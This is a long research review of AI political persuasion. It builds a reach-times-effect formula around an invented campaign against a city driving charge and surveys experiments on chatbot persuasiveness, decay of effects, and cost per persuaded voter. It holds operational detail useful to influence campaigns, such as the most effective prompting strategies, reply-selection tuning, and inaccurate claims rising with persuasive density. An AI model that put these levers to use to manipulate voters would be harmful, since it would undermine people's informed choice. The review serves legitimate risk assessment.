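# Where AI Persuasion Risk Concentrates: Direct Effects, Opinion Leaders and the Spread of Content

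## The question, the terms and a simple formula for mass persuasion

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a news article, a thousand versions of a social media post or one side of a long conversation at almost no cost, and related systems produce images, voices and video. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes a new era of "ambient synthetic content" across most social media sites and online platforms. Much of this material has no political purpose, and some of the political material is open advocacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation more narrowly than persuasion, as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Persuasion includes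 both manipulation and open advocacy.

As these tools spread, many observers feared that they would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. *Misinformation reloaded*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, calls those fears overblown. The political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, are also sceptical. They grant that AI makes content easier to produce, especially for actors with few resources, but they expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting change in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve at scale. Easier production therefore doesn't guarantee an audience or an effect, and much depends on how AI content reaches the people it might persuade.

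Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a small group wants to turn residents against the plan. The group could have a language model write 50,000 posts tailored to different kinds of residents, then publish them from hundreds of accounts. If this works, it does so because individual residents see a post, take in its argument and like the charge a little less. Most public worry about AI and opinion is about this kind of mass posting.

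Alternatively, the group could have the model make a single chart purporting to show that a similar charge elsewhere closed a third of the shops. A popular radio host finds the chart striking and describes it on air. Tens of thousands of people hear the claim from someone they already listen to, and few of them know or care that a machine drew the chart. The question is whether AI changes minds mainly through the flood or through the chart. The answer affects what should be done, because deleting fake accounts would not stop the radio host from spreading the claim.

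### The people and the routes

Exposure means that a person sees or hears a message. An unread post produces no exposure, however many copies exist. The persuasive effect of a message is the average change in attitude or behaviour among people exposed to it, compared with similar people who were not exposed.

An opinion leader is someone whose views others look to on a subject. The term comes from research in the 1940s on the "two-step flow" of communication, from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. It covers both a neighbour who has read the whole transport plan and the minister who wrote it. Political scientists use "elite" to mean a person with institutional power or a mass audience, such as a politician, a senior journalist or a major media figure. An influencer has built a large personal following on social media. Influencers matter more than they once did because,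 as the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes, anyone with an internet connection and an audience can now act as a media outlet without a newsroom or publishing house. The categories overlap. A senator with two million followers belongs to all three, while the neighbour is only an opinion leader.

AI output takes the direct route when it reaches and persuades a person without anyone they trust passing it on. It takes the relayed route when an opinion leader, a news outlet or a chatbot adopts it and passes it on to a person.

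The same item can travel by both routes. Say the group publishes its chart on a Monday, and 4,000 residents see it because a platform's algorithm puts it in their feeds. That is the direct route, since an algorithm's recommendation doesn't carry a trusted person's endorsement. On Tuesday a city councillor reposts the chart with an approving comment, and on Wednesday the local paper reports the councillor's claim. On Friday a shopkeeper asks a chatbot whether the charge would hurt her business, and the chatbot answers from the newspaper article. The councillor's followers, the paper's readers and the shopkeeper have all met the claim by the relayed route, though the shopkeeper may never see the chart.

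A chatbot can deliver a group's message directly or act as an intermediary. If the group builds a chatbot and instructs it to argue against the charge, the conversation is the group's own message and the route is direct. The shopkeeper's chatbot had no such instruction and passed on someone else's claim, much as a journalist might.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Whether a message persuaded someone is a question about two versions of the world. The political scientist Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, illustrates this with an uncle who argues about a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner. Imagine one world in which the uncle comes to dinner and another in which he misses it, and put the same survey questions to the same niece over dessert in both. The effect of the conversation is the difference between her two sets of answers. (Her opinion of the uncle is a separate matter.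 An argument can irritate her and still move her.)

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which does not. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between their average answers is evidence of the message's effect. For example, in one design from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, either with a persuader or, in the control group, with a chatbot on a neutral, non-political topic, and rated the statement again. If both groups started with the same average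 agreement, and the treatment group ended at 58 and the control group at 52, the effect would be six percentage points.

A percentage point can measure two different things, however. On a 0–100 scale, a six-point shift is a change in average warmth towards a policy. Everybody may have moved by six points, or one person in ten may have moved by sixty while the rest stayed put. In other studies, it is a change in the share of people who hold a view or take an action. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then also recoded each answer as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference, so that the average became the share of supporters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted the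 participants who completed every step of signing a real petition with their name and email address. If 20 per cent of a control group sign and 30 per cent of a treatment group do, the effect is ten percentage points, or ten extra signatures per hundred people, which is also a 50 per cent increase. Only a change in the share of people converts directly into a number of people changed, and even that is a net number, because some people may have moved the other way.

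To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers contact the same participants weeks or months later and compare the groups again. If an effect of ten points has shrunk to four by then, 40 per cent of it remains.

Instead of running an experiment, some evaluations ask raters to judge how persuasive a message looks. Chen and colleagues object that these ratings rarely track the message's effect on readers' attitudes. Even a sound experiment is limited, because the researchers supply the audience. They pay participants to watch a video or talk to a chatbot, and often tell them to focus. A campaign has to get the attention of people who are doing something else.

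### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built this difficulty into the theory of public opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his account, a person must receive a political message before they can accept or reject it. Zaller acknowledges that this distinction was older. The psychologist William McGuire had separated receiving a message, which Chaiken (1980) describes as attention and comprehension, from yielding to it. Zaller combined the distinction with an account of how people answer surveys and called the result the Receive-Accept-Sample model.

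The one-page summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out the model's four axioms. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it, meaning "to be exposed to and comprehend" them. People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Ideas that a person has thought about recently come to mind fastest. People answer survey questions by averaging over the considerations at the top of their heads, which is the "sample" in the model's name.

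This has several consequences for AI persuasion. Engagement has opposing effects, since a resident who follows city politics closely will receive more messages about the driving charge but will also be quicker to see which of them come from the other side. A resident who ignores city politics might be easy to persuade if a message reached him. *The RAS Model* therefore tests the model in sequence, using the 1988 Canadian election and its argument over free trade with the United States. It first examines who was likely to receive the parties' messages, and then who was likely to accept them. Messages also usually arrive alongside others, and Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the account to citizens who receive two opposing flows of communication at once. The axioms about memory also give a reason to expect effects to fade, because an answer given minutes after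 a conversation draws on considerations that the conversation has just made easy to recall.

Trusted people affect the acceptance step of the model. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) restates the book's claim that many citizens, facing a confusing number of issues, offer opinions based on the positions of the political figures they trust most. He mainly means party leaders, but allows for the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh. He concedes that the book understated how many opinions leaders cannot easily shape. He also worries that some of the opinions they do shape may be lip service that people repeat in surveys but disregard when they vote.

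Coppock also disputes the model's prediction of backlash, in which a message drives its opponents further away. He argues that people with very different politics move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when given the same information. If he is right, an average effect fairly describes most of the audience, but if backlash is common, an average near zero could hide large movements in both directions.

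### The formula

Put together, these steps give a simple expression for mass persuasion:

**people changed = people reached × share who take the message in × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts**

In symbols, *N = R × t × e × d*. The number reached, *R*, counts everyone who has the message in front of them, and *t* is the fraction of those people who pay attention to it and understand it, so *R × t* is the number who receive the message in Zaller's sense. Acceptance, *e*, is the change in the share of these recipients who hold the view or take the action. The last term, *d*, is the fraction of that change that remains at the later date that matters, such as polling day.

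Reach has parts of its own. It is the sender's own audience plus the audiences of everyone who relays the message, less the people counted twice:

*R = A₀ + A₁ + A₂ + … − overlap*

Here *A₀* is the sender's audience and the other terms belong to the relayers. The direct route has only *A₀*. A relayer may also change the other factors, since followers may give more attention to someone they chose to follow and be more likely to believe that person. When audiences differ in this way, the safe method is to calculate *N* for each one separately and add the results.

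The following numbers for the campaign against the driving charge are invented. The group's accounts reach 10,000 residents. Half of those who see a message take it in, and 40 per cent of any effect lasts until the council votes. An ordinary message has an effect of two percentage points. The group can either have an AI system refine the message until it is 50 per cent more persuasive, which raises the effect to three points, or leave it unchanged and get it to a radio host with 90,000 listeners, none of whom follow the group.

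| | Reached | Take it in | Effect per person | Lasts | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined message, own audience only | 10,000 | 50% | 3 points | 40% | 60 |
| Ordinary message, own audience plus the host's | 100,000 | 50% | 2 points | 40% | 400 |

The ordinary message changes between six and seven times as many people, because it has ten times the reach while the refined message has only one and a half times the effect (10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7). Without the host, the refined message would need an effect of 20 points to match it. The ordinary message would still change more people if the host's listeners were only a quarter as persuadable as the group's own followers. At an effect of half a point, 90 of those listeners would change, which makes 130 people in total with the 40 from the group's own audience.

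Because the formula multiplies reach by persuasiveness, a tenfold gain in either has the same effect. Reach matters more here because the example assumes that tenfold differences are possible in reach but not in persuasiveness. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that this is true of digital media in practice.

The formula is only an accounting tool, and it is easy to misuse. The effect *e* must be measured among people who took the message in. Experiments with paid, attentive participants roughly do this, so their results need to be multiplied by *t* to estimate the effect on people scrolling on their phones. A field trial that counted everyone who had an advertisement on their screen already includes inattentive people, so multiplying its result by *t* would discount for inattention twice. The factors should also describe the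 same audience, because the people most likely to receive a message may be the best equipped to resist it. The formula leaves out repetition and the other side's replies, either of which could matter a great deal over a long campaign.

The formula also gives the total effect of a message, whoever or whatever wrote it. AI's marginal contribution is the difference between that total and what the same group would have achieved without AI. If a volunteer had been ready to draw an equally good chart by hand, and the host had been just as willing to talk about it, 400 people would have changed their minds either way and AI would only have saved the group an afternoon's work. If nobody in the group could have made the chart, and the host would otherwise have talked about something else, AI's marginal contribution is all 400 people.

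## How much AI messages and conversations change the minds of those who see them

In the formula, *e* is a message's effect per person reached, and *d* is the share of that effect that lasts. Researchers have measured both in large randomised experiments since 2025. Most of these experiments tested conversations, in which a chatbot argues for a position and responds to what the participant types. The group fighting the driving charge would mostly publish posts, which don't respond to readers, so the two formats need separate figures.

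### A single message against a conversation

Single messages written by AI persuade people who read them. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues report three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. Messages from openly available models shifted attitudes on several policies, including divisive ones such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

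*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of messages with conversations. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement.

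Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with an AI. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did, so reading alone produced about two-thirds of the effect of talking.

Not every study finds that conversation persuades more than a static message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI message with one tailored to the reader and with an interactive exchange that encouraged the reader to think the issue through. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the earlier studies without a conversational advantage were smaller than theirs, and a difference of three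 points is easy to miss in a small sample. Conversation probably does help, as the larger experiments found, but a plain message produces most of the effect when people read it to the end.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models are only modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text, can matter more. The persuasiveness of two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, though they were thought to be the same size.

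The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade a participant most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and this model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot nearly as persuasive as a leading company's model at the time. The same method added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

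Personalisation did even less. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. If that holds for posts, the group in the driving-charge example would gain little by tailoring 50,000 of them.

The model's instructions mattered more. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence instruction and fewer than ten under the others.

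Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a subset of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

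Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

The value of a fact-heavy style also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same facts-and-evidence instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. In the transcripts, suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, while named sources and numbers had almost none. However, the study did not randomise these features,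 and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

### Adverts and elections

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare chatbots with what campaigns already do. In August 2025, they assigned some participants to the question of whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. One group watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing in favour, another talked with one of four chatbots, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. Relative to the placebo, the human advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

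That 50% advantage comes with caveats. The video lasted at most a minute, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant also had to type replies. The direct comparison also covers only one issue, because a technical fault replaced the minimum wage advert with a blank page. For that issue, the researchers took an estimate from their own earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the advert against 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment, in November 2025, brought the number of models to seven but did not include an advert.

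The advert's own result is a reason for caution. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, puts the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Support for a tuition policy is easier to shift than a vote, but the gap between that figure and the advert's 13.5 points suggests that survey conditions also enlarge the effects of ordinary campaign material. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advert's is more informative than either number alone.

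Votes are harder to change, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether conversations with AI could change them. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers then ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

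In the United States, a conversation with a chatbot moved support by about two to three points on a 0–100 scale, and opponents moved more than existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot. This shift is small for a conversation but larger than the average effect of an advert on the same kind of scale.

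Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, and compared those who had talked to one candidate's chatbot with those who had talked to the rival's. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after his chatbot than after Pierre Poilievre's, and the gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland the gaps were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki, while in the United States they were 3.1 for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. Each gap can combine a rise in a candidate's support among people who talked to his or her chatbot with a fall among those who talked to the rival's. A campaign estimating what its chatbot would gain should therefore start from the change between before and after the conversation, which was 5.0 points for Carney's chatbot.

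Facts mattered in some of these conversations. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his vote share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Carney chatbot's effect did not fall by a comparable amount. Chen and colleagues note that forbidding a model to use facts may make its conversation worse in general, which would exaggerate how much the facts contributed.

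Opinions moved most on a subject that few people follow. About 500 Massachusetts residents talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and their support moved by more than ten points. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump before any chatbot argued for him, but far fewer had settled views on psychedelics. Views on a city's driving charge are probably more like those on the ballot measure than those on the presidency, at least until local debate picks up.

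### Contests with human persuaders

Older studies found that AI was no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically zero. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments on various kinds of AI, also found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour.

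Hölbling and colleagues found large differences between the seven studies they averaged, and they stopped searching for new ones in May 2025. Seven of their twelve estimates came from single messages, and five of those seven from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. One study measured how effective readers thought a message was, rather than how much their views changed. The average is a fair summary of early models writing short texts, but it is weak evidence about a newer chatbot in a long conversation.

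The best evidence comparing AI with human persuaders comes from contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Human persuaders and AI models argued for the same UK policy positions, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives each human group's effect relative to a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
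|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in that round.

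In the first round, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and thought they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, but the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

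The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

### Why the advantage may not carry over to a short post

At full speed, the AI wrote nearly 1,900 words in an average conversation, while a post that strangers might reshare has room for perhaps 50. The restricted AI made about two checkable claims in a reply of that length and was no more persuasive than a well-prepared human. The writer of a post also can't find out what a reader objects to and answer it.

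So the group in the driving-charge example should not expect an AI-written post to beat a good human-written one by margins close to those in the table. The post may still persuade people. A 200-word AI message moved people by six or seven points, and the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater. But the AI loses its lead over a skilled writer, and with it most of what it could add through the quality of its argument. AI could still contribute by making posts cheaper to produce, or by writing them for a group that has no skilled writer.

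Even more of the supporting material is lost when someone relays a message. A radio host who likes the group's chart will describe one striking number, not read out 37 claims. If that number convinces listeners, it does so with only the host's help, without the many supporting claims that gave the chatbot its edge. The density that helps in a private conversation could even make a post less likely to spread, since somebody has to read it and want to pass it on.

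This is an inference, because the slowed-down AI still held conversations of about six turns and nobody in the experiment reshared anything. A group could try to make short posts more persuasive by having AI write thousands and keeping only the best. The reply-picking method in the 2025 experiments worked on the same principle, but its gains ranged from under one point for commercial models to about three for the small Llama model. Dense argument should keep its advantage where people talk to the group's own chatbot, so it mainly helps the direct route.

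### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with neutral conversations.

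The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the others raised it by 23.7. With so few conditions and such similar effects on signing, a modest link between attitudes and action could have gone undetected. Even so, how far a chatbot shifts opinion is a poor guide to how many signatures it would get.

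In an exploratory analysis, the two effects also seemed to occur in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A chatbot might therefore help the group opposing the driving charge get annoyed residents to sign an objection, even if it changed nobody's mind.

Donations followed a similar pattern in the contests with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are real actions, but they require little of participants, who could take them as soon as the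 conversation ended. Voting or donating monthly requires more and usually happens later.

### What remains after weeks and months

Researchers have gone back to participants in several of these experiments, and the effects usually shrink a good deal.

Two studies differ on how long the effects of a brief chatbot conversation last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with either a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy or one that talked about cats and dogs. Those who discussed Republicans became warmer towards them, but most of the warmth had gone a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no decay after two weeks, but it studied only about 50 people, so its estimate is very uncertain and larger studies deserve more weight.

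| Study | Outcome | Time since conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | A faint trace |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 experiments | Policy attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Vargiu and Nai, on the US election experiment | Candidate preference | About 1 month | Roughly one-third |
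| Hackenburg and colleagues, contests with experts | Policy attitudes | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contests with experts | Donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The estimate that one-third of the effect persisted in the American election experiment is less certain than it looks. Lin and colleagues first estimated how far the conversation moved people that day, then how well their answers that day predicted their answers a month later. Random assignment supports only the first step. When the groups were compared directly after a month, people who had talked with the Harris chatbot were 3.0 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for her, about the same difference as at the start. For Trump, the difference was zero. Both estimates had margins of error of about two and a half points, so they are consistent with anything from the Trump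 effect disappearing completely to the Harris effect barely fading.

In the longest and most informative follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people in September 2026 who had argued about policy with an AI or a human, most of them ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The AI's remaining effect is evidence that participants weren't just being polite in their original answers, since few would still be trying to please a researcher after most of a year.

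The effect seems to decay quickly at first and slowly afterwards. About 14 per cent of it remained after five to ten months, whereas only 1 per cent would have remained after five months if people had kept losing 60 per cent a month, as they did in the first. These figures come from different experiments with different models, so the curve is rough. They suggest that one conversation in the last week of a campaign has as much effect as several in the previous year, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up, which these follow-ups did not test.

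Suppose 1,000 residents talk to the group's chatbot and it raises opposition to the driving charge by about 20 percentage points, as much as the chatbots shifted support for the tuition policy. The charge would have about 200 extra opponents that day. If 40 per cent of the effect lasts a month, about 80 extra opponents would remain for a vote held then. If 14 per cent lasts until the following year, about 28 would remain.

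### The effect of paying for attention

The hardest part of that illustration to achieve is getting 1,000 residents to take part. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments and screened some people out. The 2025 experiments, for example, excluded anyone who failed a short writing test. The results describe people who have agreed to read and type about politics for several minutes.

Participants in those 2025 experiments, however, could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven. Many people seem willing to continue a political conversation with an AI once they begin. But the participants had already chosen to do a survey, so this is weak evidence about how many people would begin such a conversation at home. A reviewer of the election experiments raised the same worry in the published file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025),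 writing that people who spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than those who would ignore it.

The choice of issues probably raises the measured effects too. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg and colleagues picked positions with moderate initial support, so that opinion had room to move in either direction. Campaigns often fight over questions on which many people are already at one end of the scale. In the later contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

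Outside a survey, people also hear from the other side. A ten-point effect from one uncontested conversation might largely disappear if a rival's chatbot or a well-informed friend replied the next day. People may also distrust the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk respondents out of economic misconceptions if they saw it as politically biased. People would probably see a chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign as biased too.

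The measured effects are still real, but these objections limit the finding of a large *e* to people who pay close attention to a dense argument on a question they have not settled. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the typical conversation in their contests, which took 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

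## Why getting an audience limits direct AI persuasion

The participants in the experiments described so far had already agreed to read or type. A campaign that tries to persuade people directly has to find an audience first. In a December 2025 preprint, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues that finding an audience usually matters more than having a convincing message.

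### The exposure argument

Tappin objects that most research on political adverts, misinformation and AI propaganda shows people a message and measures how far they move. That leaves out how many people would have seen the message in ordinary life. His argument runs as follows:

1. The mass effect of digital content depends on how much it changes each person exposed and on how many people that is.
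2. Exposure varies enormously. The most widely seen content can have an audience tens or even hundreds of times the usual size.
3. Persuasiveness varies much less. A message that outdoes the average one by a similar factor is rare.
4. So an average message with a very large audience generally has more impact than an excellent message with an ordinary audience.

Few people would dispute the first step, which is just the multiplication in the formula for *N*. The claim about persuasiveness needs evidence, and some of the best comes from television adverts. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign, using 49 real adverts. The average advert moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Effects were similar for attack and positive adverts, for candidate and outside-group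 sponsors, and for Democratic and Republican viewers. AI has widened the range of persuasiveness somewhat, but by far less than a factor of ten. In the contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as untrained online workers.

However, those comparisons hold the format fixed. A ten-minute conversation might have a hundred times the effect of a post someone scrolls past in two seconds. The claim that persuasiveness varies little is therefore safest when it compares posts with other posts, or chatbots with other chatbots. A campaign choosing between formats has to consider how many people will accept each one.

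Audience size can also vary widely without being something a campaign can control. Some posts reach a hundred times more people than others, but the group fighting the driving charge can't simply decide that its next post will be one of them. It can, however, decide to use a better model. If large audiences were mostly luck, working on the message might still be sensible, even though luck explained most of the difference in outcomes. In practice, the exposure argument therefore depends on how the cost of reaching one more attentive person compares with the cost of being more convincing.

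### What a persuaded voter costs

In their 2025 study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining one lasting supporter through a chatbot conversation and through a video. They had found that a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. They used the 5-point figure for their cost estimates.

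For video, Chen and colleagues considered YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the researchers asked academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain on YouTube. Twelve of the 17 people they approached answered, with a median estimate of 14 per cent and a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest estimate, which cut the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of adverts in the 2024 election at $50 per thousand showings, so persuading one voter would cost $100.

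The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and 55 people sent it at least one message. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. A second set of adverts offered $1 for taking part, and the researchers also priced conversations on Prolific. They assumed that every conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so 20 conversations would produce one supporter.

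| How people were invited | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta adverts, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta adverts offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not applicable | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

On these figures the chatbot is cheaper than the advert by a quarter to a half. The estimate survived peer review almost unchanged: the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* puts the chatbot's cost at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

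Direct AI persuasion is hard to scale because few people will talk to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to every one of them would produce about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert offering a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, saw the advert and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues think this may be an upper bound, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. By comparison, a month of YouTube adverts would reach about 42 million people and produce 21,000 supporters even with the harshest discount.

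In the previous section's driving charge example, 1,000 residents talked to the group's chatbot. At the same response rate, the group would have to show a paid invitation to about 113,000 people to get that many, which is more than the population of many cities.

### The assumption that decides the ranking

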